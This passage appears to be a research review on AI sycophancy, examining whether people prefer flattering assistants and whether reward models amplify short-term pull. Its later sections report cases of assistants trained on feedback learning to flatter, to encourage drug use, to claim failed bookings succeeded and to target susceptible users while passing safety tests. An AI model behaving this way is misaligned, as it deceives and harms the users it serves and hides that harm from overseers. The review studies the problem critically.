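Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from Carroll and colleagues' mathematics but think that an assistant can't avoid influencing people and should do so within limits. Their target is a person's true well-being over time, which includes both objective goods and satisfied preferences. Since nobody can observe this directly, the assistant would work from an estimate and obey five constraints:

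- It should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should approve of the result when she looks back.
- It should change her preferences only so much and so fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second constraint on its own would allow Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob approves of it. The fourth rules it out if the conspiracy theories are false. Walter's choir practice involves no false beliefs, so the constraints can distinguish his case from Bob's, which the numbers alone could not do. The constraints help less with Nadia, because giving up the novel and using the candid assistant would satisfy the first one equally well.

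How far the assistant may push Walter depends mainly on the third constraint, which Kanwal and Tran write as a budget:

sum over time of distance(preferences with the assistant, preferences under a baseline) ≤ B

They leave both B and the baseline open. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching assistant, what a human tutor would have done. They accept that a no-intervention baseline works badly when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. With B at zero, Walter's preferences may still change, but only as they would have under the baseline. If that baseline is minimal intervention, the assistant can do nothing to make him want company. With a large B, it could spend a year trying to make him want company, and he might be grateful, but someone other than Walter would have chosen B.

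## Whether people prefer AI responses that serve them worse

Nadia, Walter and the student are invented, but since 2025 several research teams have run randomised experiments in which real people talked to assistants that flattered them, befriended them or explained things in different styles. The experiments provide good evidence about what people like, weaker evidence about whether people end up worse off, and even weaker evidence about whether temptation or mistaken belief is the cause.

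### An assistant that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants side with the user. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

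They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had done what one of these posters did, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

Participants who discussed a real conflict with the affirming assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more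 likely to return with similar questions.

Each participant talked to only one kind of assistant, so nobody chose between them, and the ratings resemble a thumbs-up more than a preference comparison. Willingness to apologise is a doubtful measure of the participant's own welfare, because an apology mainly benefits the other person, and in some quarrels the user is better off standing firm. The community's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined conflicts, but the real ones came with no verdict. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they can't show whether any friendship suffered.

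Mistaken belief probably explains much of the result. Participants often described the affirming assistant as objective, fair or honest, and in one experiment affirmation had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who believes an impartial adviser has sided with her has good reason to rate it highly and no reason to apologise. She may also enjoy hearing that she was right. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would have had to tell participants that the assistant was built to take their side and then ask for a second rating. They told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply changed their judgment just as much.

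Cheng and colleagues used a critical assistant for comparison and had no neutral group, because they found that readers often took neutral replies for approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did. Blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, but this result is a reason for caution about the size of Cheng and colleagues' effects.

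Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 Americans to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three assistants: the sycophantic one, the neutral one and one that challenged the user's views. The assistants were unlabeled and came in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

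People who picked the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Mistaken belief is therefore a weaker explanation here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, since people didn't seem to choose the assistant for its advice. But they didn't know that it would affirm almost anything they told it, and some of them might have felt less understood if they had.

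Participants chose right after the conversations, so their choice corresponds to Nadia's on Monday evening, and they weren't asked for one like her choice on Sunday. The 273 people who picked the sycophantic assistant could include many like Nadia or many like Joan, who would choose flattery on any day. In another of the team's experiments, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want for a personal problem. They valued care and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. This suggests that people may go to an assistant for advice and then keep talking to it for sympathy. They may not reject that sympathy on reflection, though, since someone who would rather have it from her sister may still welcome it from software.

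Ibrahim and colleagues tested longer use by randomly assigning 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

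The difference in satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation, on a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. They found no clear difference in how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility. Emotional well-being didn't differ between the assistants either. The evidence on self-image conflicts. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint that found the effect named in the title, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not find it over three weeks.

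They suggest that people became less satisfied because they had started judging other people against the assistant. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. If that explanation is right, the participants' friends were as understanding as before and only seemed less so by comparison. A hedonist would count the lost satisfaction as a small harm. On an objective-list account, it's less clear that people had been harmed yet, because they saw their friends as often as before.

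The people who chose between assistants had not spent three weeks using one, and those who had could not switch. So nobody picked the sycophantic assistant knowing that it might make them less satisfied with their friends. Some might have picked it anyway, because a drop of a fifth of a point is a small loss in exchange for an assistant that makes them feel understood.

### Wanting and liking

Someone who keeps going back to an assistant may not enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that *liking*, the pleasure of having something, can occur without *wanting*, the pull towards getting it. In experiments he began in the 1980s, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food, but they made the same facial movements of pleasure as other rats when researchers put sugar on their tongues. Berridge and Terry Robinson later argued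 that in addiction, repeated drug use can strengthen wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

Wanting in this sense is narrower than in everyday speech. It is a reaction to a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette packet, and it can conflict with a person's considered desire to quit. People learn through repetition which cues come before a reward, so those cues can keep triggering wanting after the reward has become dull.

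The habit formula from the screen-time experiment shows how a chatbot could still attract a user as strongly after she comes to enjoy it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new user enjoys her first conversation at 5 and each later one by 0.1 less. Each conversation adds one unit to her habit stock, 80% of the total carries over to the next conversation, and each unit carried over adds 0.5 to the attraction. After 20 conversations her enjoyment has fallen to 3, but habit adds about 2, so the next conversation attracts her about as strongly as the first did. Most of the habit forms early, with the stock reaching nearly 90% of its ceiling after 10 conversations.

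A gap between wanting and liking doesn't prove temptation. Someone training for a marathon may enjoy running less each week and still want to run for reasons she endorses. Temptation can also occur without a gap, as when someone on a diet wants a Mars bar and enjoys every bite. But if a person is drawn to something she enjoys less and less and gets no other benefit from, it is more likely that she would reject it on reflection.

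### A month with a warmer assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, using a steering vector. This is a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with a trait, in this case behaving as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Adding the vector while the model writes makes it warmer, chattier and more inclined to talk about its supposed feelings, while subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

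The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. All figures except the health scores are points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warmer versions compared with colder | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | 11 higher in the first session | Lead shrank to 4 by session 20 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 higher | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
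| Feeling understood and connected | 10 higher | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 higher at the end | Difference adjusts for intentions at the start |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Scores at the end, adjusted for the start |

The warmer versions' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session and the colder versions' ratings rose by about 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on people's first reactions overestimates how much they will like a warm assistant later. They are right about the size of the lead, but after a month people still found the warmer versions slightly more engaging. A reward model trained on first reactions would therefore have ranked the versions correctly by that standard, but with too large a difference in scores.

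The health outcomes are the best measure of welfare in any of these experiments. Kirk and colleagues used established questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The estimated effect of a warmer assistant was zero for emotional health and 0.04 standard deviations for social health, and the margins of error exclude effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People therefore favoured an assistant that served them no better than the alternative, but also no worse.

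The comparison between conversation topics is slightly stronger evidence that people prefer AI responses that serve them worse. People assigned to discuss personal matters found the assistant more engaging at first than people assigned to discuss politics, and came to rely on it more. But after a month, their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. They ended up about as well as a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to an assistant only once, while the people who discussed politics ended up better than that group. So personal conversations may have lacked a benefit that political conversations had, rather than done harm. This is tentative because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

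It is unclear whether wanting grew while liking faded, because the main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is quite different from Berridge's cue-triggered pull. This sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A habit like the one in the invented example would have grown mostly in the first two weeks, so the increase looks more like sadness about losing access. The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence. It was higher after a month with a warmer version, but a single conversation with a warmer version made no clear difference a month later.

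Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own wanting and liking rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people, while 23% showed the worrying combination of rising wanting and falling liking. That is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two had moved independently, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. In most people, wanting and liking moved together. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the worrying combination. Among those who also discussed personal matters, it was about one more for every 11.

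At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. This was one of the few behavioural measures, and it showed no clear overall difference between the warmer and colder versions. The trial has no data on whether people would have kept returning voluntarily, because talking to the assistant every weekday was part of the study. However, 89% of participants completed it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports another month-long trial, in which only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. With so many dropouts, those who remained may have been the ones who got on best with the assistant.

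Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people disliked the most intense version. The results don't imply that colder models are better. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm, at a little over half the level where these measures peaked.

### Explanations people like and explanations that help

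A person who asks whether a claim is true presumably wants the right answer, even if they also enjoy warmth. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims as true or false and offered them advice in eight styles. Among these styles, Oracle simply stated the key fact, Scaffold Explanation led the reader to a conclusion step by step, Socratic Questioning asked about missing evidence, and Alternative Framing surrounded the relevant facts with distracting context. Overall accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it.

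Scaffold Explanation raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, but participants ranked it third among the styles. They ranked Alternative Framing first, though its gain of about 10 points was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that people prefer help that serves them worse, but several problems weaken it. The paper is inconsistent about whether Scaffold Explanation or Oracle helped most. Third place also means little, since the four styles in the middle of the ranking did not differ significantly from one another. Each style was always paired with its own five claims, so a style could do well because its claims were easy to correct. And 65% of the claims were false, so any style that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores even if it didn't help them tell true from false.

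Participants said they liked short, simple advice, perhaps because they were slightly tempted to avoid effort. The timings don't fit that explanation well. People ranked Oracle, the fastest style, in the middle. Their favourite style took about 7 seconds longer per claim than Oracle, and Scaffold Explanation took about 12 seconds longer, so choosing the favourite over Scaffold Explanation saved only about 5 seconds.

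Mistaken belief is at least as plausible an explanation. Confidence rose after every style of advice, including the styles that didn't improve accuracy, so people may have felt helped when they weren't. They learned after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, but five results per style are too few for them to notice a difference of 12 percentage points. It's also unclear how much a wrong answer mattered to them. The claims were about things like where a television series is set, and the researchers paid participants $12 for taking part. Someone with no stake in the answer may well have been better off with pleasant advice.

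The advice people disliked also wasn't always good for them. They ranked Interpretive Alternative lowest. It raised doubts and left the reader to resolve them, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. Socratic Questioning took 18 seconds longer than Oracle and didn't help either. A developer who assumed that unpopular, effortful responses must be beneficial would have slowed users down without making them more accurate.

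### Advice that people follow, and company that helps

Following an assistant's advice is a stronger endorsement than a high rating, because it takes effort. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. The figure was still 62% among those who had called their problem very severe.

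By the follow-up, their well-being was no different from the control group's. It had been lower just after the conversation, perhaps because talking about a problem is less fun than talking about a hobby. This is good evidence that people can trust and act on advice without being measurably better off. It isn't evidence of harm, and because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether both groups would have done worse without one. One conversation may also be too little to change how someone's life is going.

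Temptation probably doesn't explain these results, since acting on advice about health or work usually means doing the harder thing. It is more plausible that people overestimate how good the advice is, though they do seem to pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were much less willing to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, slightly more people followed the advice when the assistant had access to their personal details (78% against 74%), and they also reported higher well-being than those who got impersonal advice, so in this trial the more persuasive advice was also better for people.

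Other studies find agreement between what people like and what helps them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice above the most popular Reddit replies for both effectiveness and warmth. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to improve students' well-being. Students with the app did better over time on positive mood, loneliness and belonging, though the effects on loneliness and belonging were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units.

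Chatbots seem to help less with loneliness when people use them simply for company. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either talking to a supportive chatbot, talking to another student or writing a short journal entry, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The newsletter selfctrl's *Can chatbots cure loneliness* reports that the chatbot improved students' mood compared with the journal but did not reduce their loneliness, while talking to another student did. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four countries. Lonely people turned to chatbots more, and those who used them more became lonelier. The study was observational, so something else could have caused both the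 chatbot use and the loneliness.

These results matter for someone like Walter, whose chatbot may lift his mood every evening but leave him as lonely as before. His good ratings would then be accurate about his evenings but wouldn't show whether the chatbot helped him over the year. This can happen without temptation or false belief, because nobody asked him about the whole year.

Choosing a chatbot may itself lead a user to rate it more highly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, and then talked to one or the other. The AI's advantage came mainly from people who had wanted an AI and got one. However, a language model also rated the AI's replies for empathy, and its ratings gave no sign that these people had received better replies. Users of a chatbot app have all chosen it, so they will tend to rate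 its replies more favourably than other people would rate the same replies.

### Which result looks most like temptation

Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing temptation. Their participants were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future even as their enjoyment faded, and their health did not improve. They found the warmer versions of the assistant no more helpful than the colder ones, so overestimating its usefulness doesn't explain the attraction. But they may still have been mistaken about what companionship would do for them. Warmer versions also made participants more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, which gives them a different reason to be sad at parting from one.

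None of the experiments shows that people would reject their preference on reflection, and the available evidence on reflective attitudes is indirect. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress, though many are unsure. This is a judgment about other people, and those who hold it may make an exception for themselves. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities people state for AI with the features they reward in its responses. People who rated safety as more important did not clearly reward refusals and disclaimers more than others did. Their stated priorities may have had little influence on their ratings, or they may not have seen a disclaimer as a sign of safety.

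The experiments also don't track how a person's own choice between two responses affects her life. Ibrahim and colleagues measured choices in one group and effects in another, and the other teams assigned people to an assistant or a style of advice. So if an assistant leaves people worse off on average, the harm could still fall mainly on those who would not have chosen it.

No one offered participants a commitment choice either, of the kind Allcott and colleagues used with screen time. A trial like Kirk and colleagues' could easily add one. On Friday, participants who had tried both a warm and a plain assistant would choose which one to have the following Wednesday, and on Wednesday they could change their minds. If most of those who switched chose the warm assistant, and some participants had paid on Friday to make their choice of the plain one binding, that would be strong evidence of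 temptation.

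## Whether reward models learn and amplify short-term pull

In several of those experiments, people gave high ratings to an assistant that did them no measurable good. This affects training only if a reward model learns the short-term pull behind such ratings and training then pushes the assistant towards it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general risk with algorithms trained on behaviour. The designers of a recommender system hope to identify preferences, but the system predicts clicks, and people can click mindlessly.

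### Welfare plus pull

Suppose a person who compares responses acts on w + t, where w is what a response adds to her welfare and t is its short-term pull, both in the units of Bradley-Terry scores. With enough of her picks, a reward model would learn w + t for each response, up to a constant. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, we can't tell from choices alone how much of a score is welfare and how much is pull. If w is the long-run value for the student, it is 13 for the lesson and 10 for the solution. On the night, she acts as if they were worth 9.4 and 10, so t is −3.6 for the lesson and 0 for the solution.

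Whether training on such scores helps or harms her depends on how w and t vary across the responses an assistant might write to one prompt. Suppose they are jointly normal with means of zero, standard deviations of 1 for w and 2 for t, and a correlation of ρ. One simple way to optimise is best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with N = 16, a developer who could select on w itself would gain an average of about 1.77 in welfare.

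Selecting on w + t gives a response whose score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, but only some of that is welfare. For jointly normal quantities, expected w rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope is Cov(w, w + t) / Var(w + t). Multiplying the slope by 1.77 standard deviations of the score gives

expected gain in w = 1.77 × Cov(w, w + t) / SD(w + t)

where Cov(w, w + t) = Var(w) + Cov(w, t) = 1 + 2ρ, and SD(w + t) = √(5 + 4ρ).

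If w and t are uncorrelated, the gain is 1.77 × 1/2.24, or about 0.79. If their correlation is −0.6, the gain is 1.77 × (−0.2)/1.61, or about −0.22, so the selected response is worse for her on average than one picked at random.

| Responses to choose from | Gain in w, selecting on w | Selecting on w + t, correlation 0 | Selecting on w + t, correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
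| 16 | 1.77 | 0.79 | −0.22 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.05 | −0.29 |

The developer would not notice the welfare loss in the last column, because the reward score keeps rising. With 16 responses, the score rises by 2.85 because pull rises by 3.07 while welfare falls by 0.22.

Selection does harm when Cov(w, w + t) is below zero. Written out, the condition is

Var(w) + Cov(w, t) < 0, or equivalently ρ < −SD(w)/SD(t)

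which is −0.5 with these numbers. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so harm is impossible unless pull varies more than welfare across the available responses. Pull must also be concentrated in the worse ones. When someone asks for code, responses differ a lot in whether the code works and probably not much in how tempting they are, so the condition is unlikely to hold. It is easier to meet when Nadia wants to hear about her chapter, since every reply is competent and the main difference is how much it flatters her.

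The model assumes a straight-line relationship, so more selection can't turn a gain into a loss. A real relationship can bend, as in the earlier example of lively content, where making it more tempting helped users up to a point and then hurt them. The model also leaves out errors in the reward model that are unrelated to w, which would shrink the gain but couldn't make it negative. It doesn't include differences in pull from person to person, or the fact that developers combine several reward signals and penalise the assistant for moving far from its starting point. Someone who thinks choice is the best evidence of welfare would count t as part of w, and then selection can't do harm by definition.

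The derivation also doesn't depend on t being temptation. It would work equally well if t were a weakness for bullet points or a false belief that confident answers are correct. So evidence that training on people's picks makes an assistant worse doesn't by itself show that temptation is the cause.

### What users rate highly

The largest body of data on real ratings comes from Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to look for *disempowerment potential* in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

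To find out whether people liked such conversations, they ran the classifier on a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The table shows how the rate differed where the classifier found moderate or severe potential, and where it found signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| Type of distortion | Example | Thumbs-up rate where it could happen | Thumbs-up rate where it seemed to have happened |
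|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms that a user's colleagues are conspiring against him | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgments | The assistant declares a user's husband a narcissist | Above the overall rate | Well below it |
| Actions | The assistant scripts a message to an ex-partner, and the user sends it | Above the overall rate | Well below it |

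A reward model trained on these ratings alone could learn to favour all three. But the first row looks like mistaken belief rather than temptation. Most users who adopted a false belief kept it and expressed no regret, so they would probably give the same rating if asked again on a calm day.

The last row is closer to temptation. Some users sent a message the assistant had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret about it and linked it to the assistant, and people who regret a message tend to rate the conversation badly. The result does show that a thumbs-up given before the message is sent can miss regret the same user might report an hour later.

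The high ratings also call for caution because the sample includes only people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may explain part of the gap as well. Over the thirteen full months, the overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, and disempowerment potential also became more common. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users were giving higher ratings overall. Timing can account for at most about 4 percentage points of the gap, which is the difference between the best month and the overall rate.

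If training were amplifying pull, we would expect disempowerment potential to grow, and it did. The growth sped up around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued over several months instead of jumping at the release, and users also disclosed more vulnerability as the year went on. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the growth to any one cause. They also found that the monthly share of rated interactions about mental health correlated with the share that had disempowerment potential (0.92 over about 14 months). This adds little, because two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated whether or not one causes the other.

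### A preference model that stays neutral

A company can use a reward model that draws on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic calls a preference model and had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a poor reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and another model classified each response by whether it supported the distortion.

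These responses won about as often when the preference model chose among more candidates, which suggests that it neither rewarded nor penalised them much. This is the best evidence against the idea that reward models always amplify what users enjoy in the moment. However, it comes from one developer's preference model and from prompts that aren't typical of real use, so other reward models may behave differently.

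A flat average can also hide preferences in both directions. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to decide for her what to do next. One response tells her to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that she knows her situation better and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first response 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is about 73%.

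The judging model classed the first response as supporting disempowerment. But the user asked for a decision because she couldn't think straight, and she may still be glad of it the next day. People sometimes want, on reflection, to hand over a small choice, so the measure doesn't separate temptation from sensible delegation. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer. They also found that their judge sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason, or because one contained a phrase such as "but you know best", and this unreliability makes a real trend harder to detect.

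### Training an assistant on hearts

Meta trained an assistant on user feedback and released it to real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict whether a response would get one.

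They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted engagement. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is weak evidence of satisfaction because people also return to products they would rather use less, as in Kleinberg and his co-authors' example of the potato-chip host.

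The reward model predicted the change in hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the heart score received. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

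| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | Lower by a similar amount |

Meta assigned users to the versions at random, so the heart score caused the increase. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When training put too much weight on hearts, the assistant also began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the assistant had learned to prompt them to do so. Such a farewell doesn't improve the answer before it and seems to work by cueing a habit. This makes it the clearest example in these studies of a reward model learning a kind of short-term pull that training then amplified.

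A cheerful goodbye is also close to harmless. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was worse off, and their helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' picks. Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall, so pull and welfare may not have been negatively correlated in this case. Helpfulness still fell, which the researchers attribute to competition, because training that concentrates more on hearts can improve other things less. Hearts and safety were negatively correlated, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal even when refusing is right. Filtering the training data for this bias barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

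### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows how a model can become sycophantic when other rewards fail to counteract user feedback. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The thumbs data were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how ChatGPT used memory and fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish results from a version trained without the thumbs data. The episode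 therefore supports the claim that thumbs data contributed but doesn't show how much.

The formula for best-of-N selection shows how adding such a signal could go wrong without an obvious failure. Suppose the primary signal measured welfare, w, exactly and the developer added user feedback, w + t, with equal weight, so that selection acted on 2w + t. With a correlation of −0.6 between w and t, the best of 16 responses still gains 0.79 in welfare, compared with 1.77 on the primary signal alone. But pull, t, rises by 1.58, whereas the primary signal alone would have lowered it by 2.12. The resulting assistant flatters people much more than the original model did, but it is also more useful. No real signal measures welfare exactly, but this would fit with OpenAI's report that its standard evaluations generally looked good.

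The early trials with users also looked good. OpenAI released the model because these users seemed to like it, even though some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This suggests that users' first reactions differed from what they would have thought later, but OpenAI did not report ratings from the same people at two different times. Many users may also have mistaken the flattery for an honest opinion, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did.

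### When only a few people are susceptible

So far the formula has treated all users alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if only a few users reward harmful responses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds, without a reward model. The ratings came from users simulated by language models.

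The simulated conversations were of four kinds, and the reasons for misleading ratings differed:

- In therapy conversations, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the user disliked hearing about the error.
- In advice conversations, a user was undecided about a harmful act and gave better ratings after enjoying it.
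- In political conversations, a user rewarded agreement.

The assistant learned to encourage drug use, to claim that failed bookings had gone through, to leave out the risks of harmful acts and to agree with extreme opinions. In most cases it had behaved well before training and changed within a few rounds. The therapy conversations are the closest to temptation, while the booking conversations involve only mistaken belief. The advice conversations resemble present bias, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

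A follow-up experiment made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave those users a background that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from these clues and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An average over all users would hardly show this harm. Suppose 98% of users feel no pull and gain 1.77 from the best of 16 responses, while the other 2% lose 0.22. The average gain is 1.73, almost the same as if nobody had been harmed. In the simulations, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the safety scores but had little effect on the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the assistant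 sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The experiment shows that a small amount of such feedback may be enough, provided the assistant can tell which users will give it. The planted clues made those users easier to identify than they might be in practice, though people who talk to a chatbot every night reveal a lot about themselves. The experiment can't show that real users give such feedback, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward.

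### Automatic and deliberate behaviour

Another way to look for pull is to compare algorithms trained on different kinds of choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm trained on quick reactions should pick up more prejudice than people would endorse on reflection. The paper audits the algorithms behind two Facebook features in the United States and India. These are News Feed, where people react to posts fairly automatically, and People You May Know, where they decide more deliberately whom to add as a friend.

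Agan and colleagues found that the News Feed favoured people's own groups. For example, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know. One would expect this pattern if algorithms pick up more of what people do without thinking when they learn from less considered behaviour.

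The Facebook study is also the closest this evidence comes to comparing tempted and calm data, but the match is loose. The two algorithms do different jobs, and Facebook may have built them differently in ways that affect bias. Prejudice also differs from temptation, since someone can react automatically to a friend's post without wanting anything she would regret. BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published a version of the paper, notes that the researchers use "preferences" as shorthand for considered choices. They don't claim to know what anyone truly wants. Agan (2025) has since registered an online laboratory experiment to test the same idea, which could remove the differences between the two Facebook products.

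### Style and inherited taste

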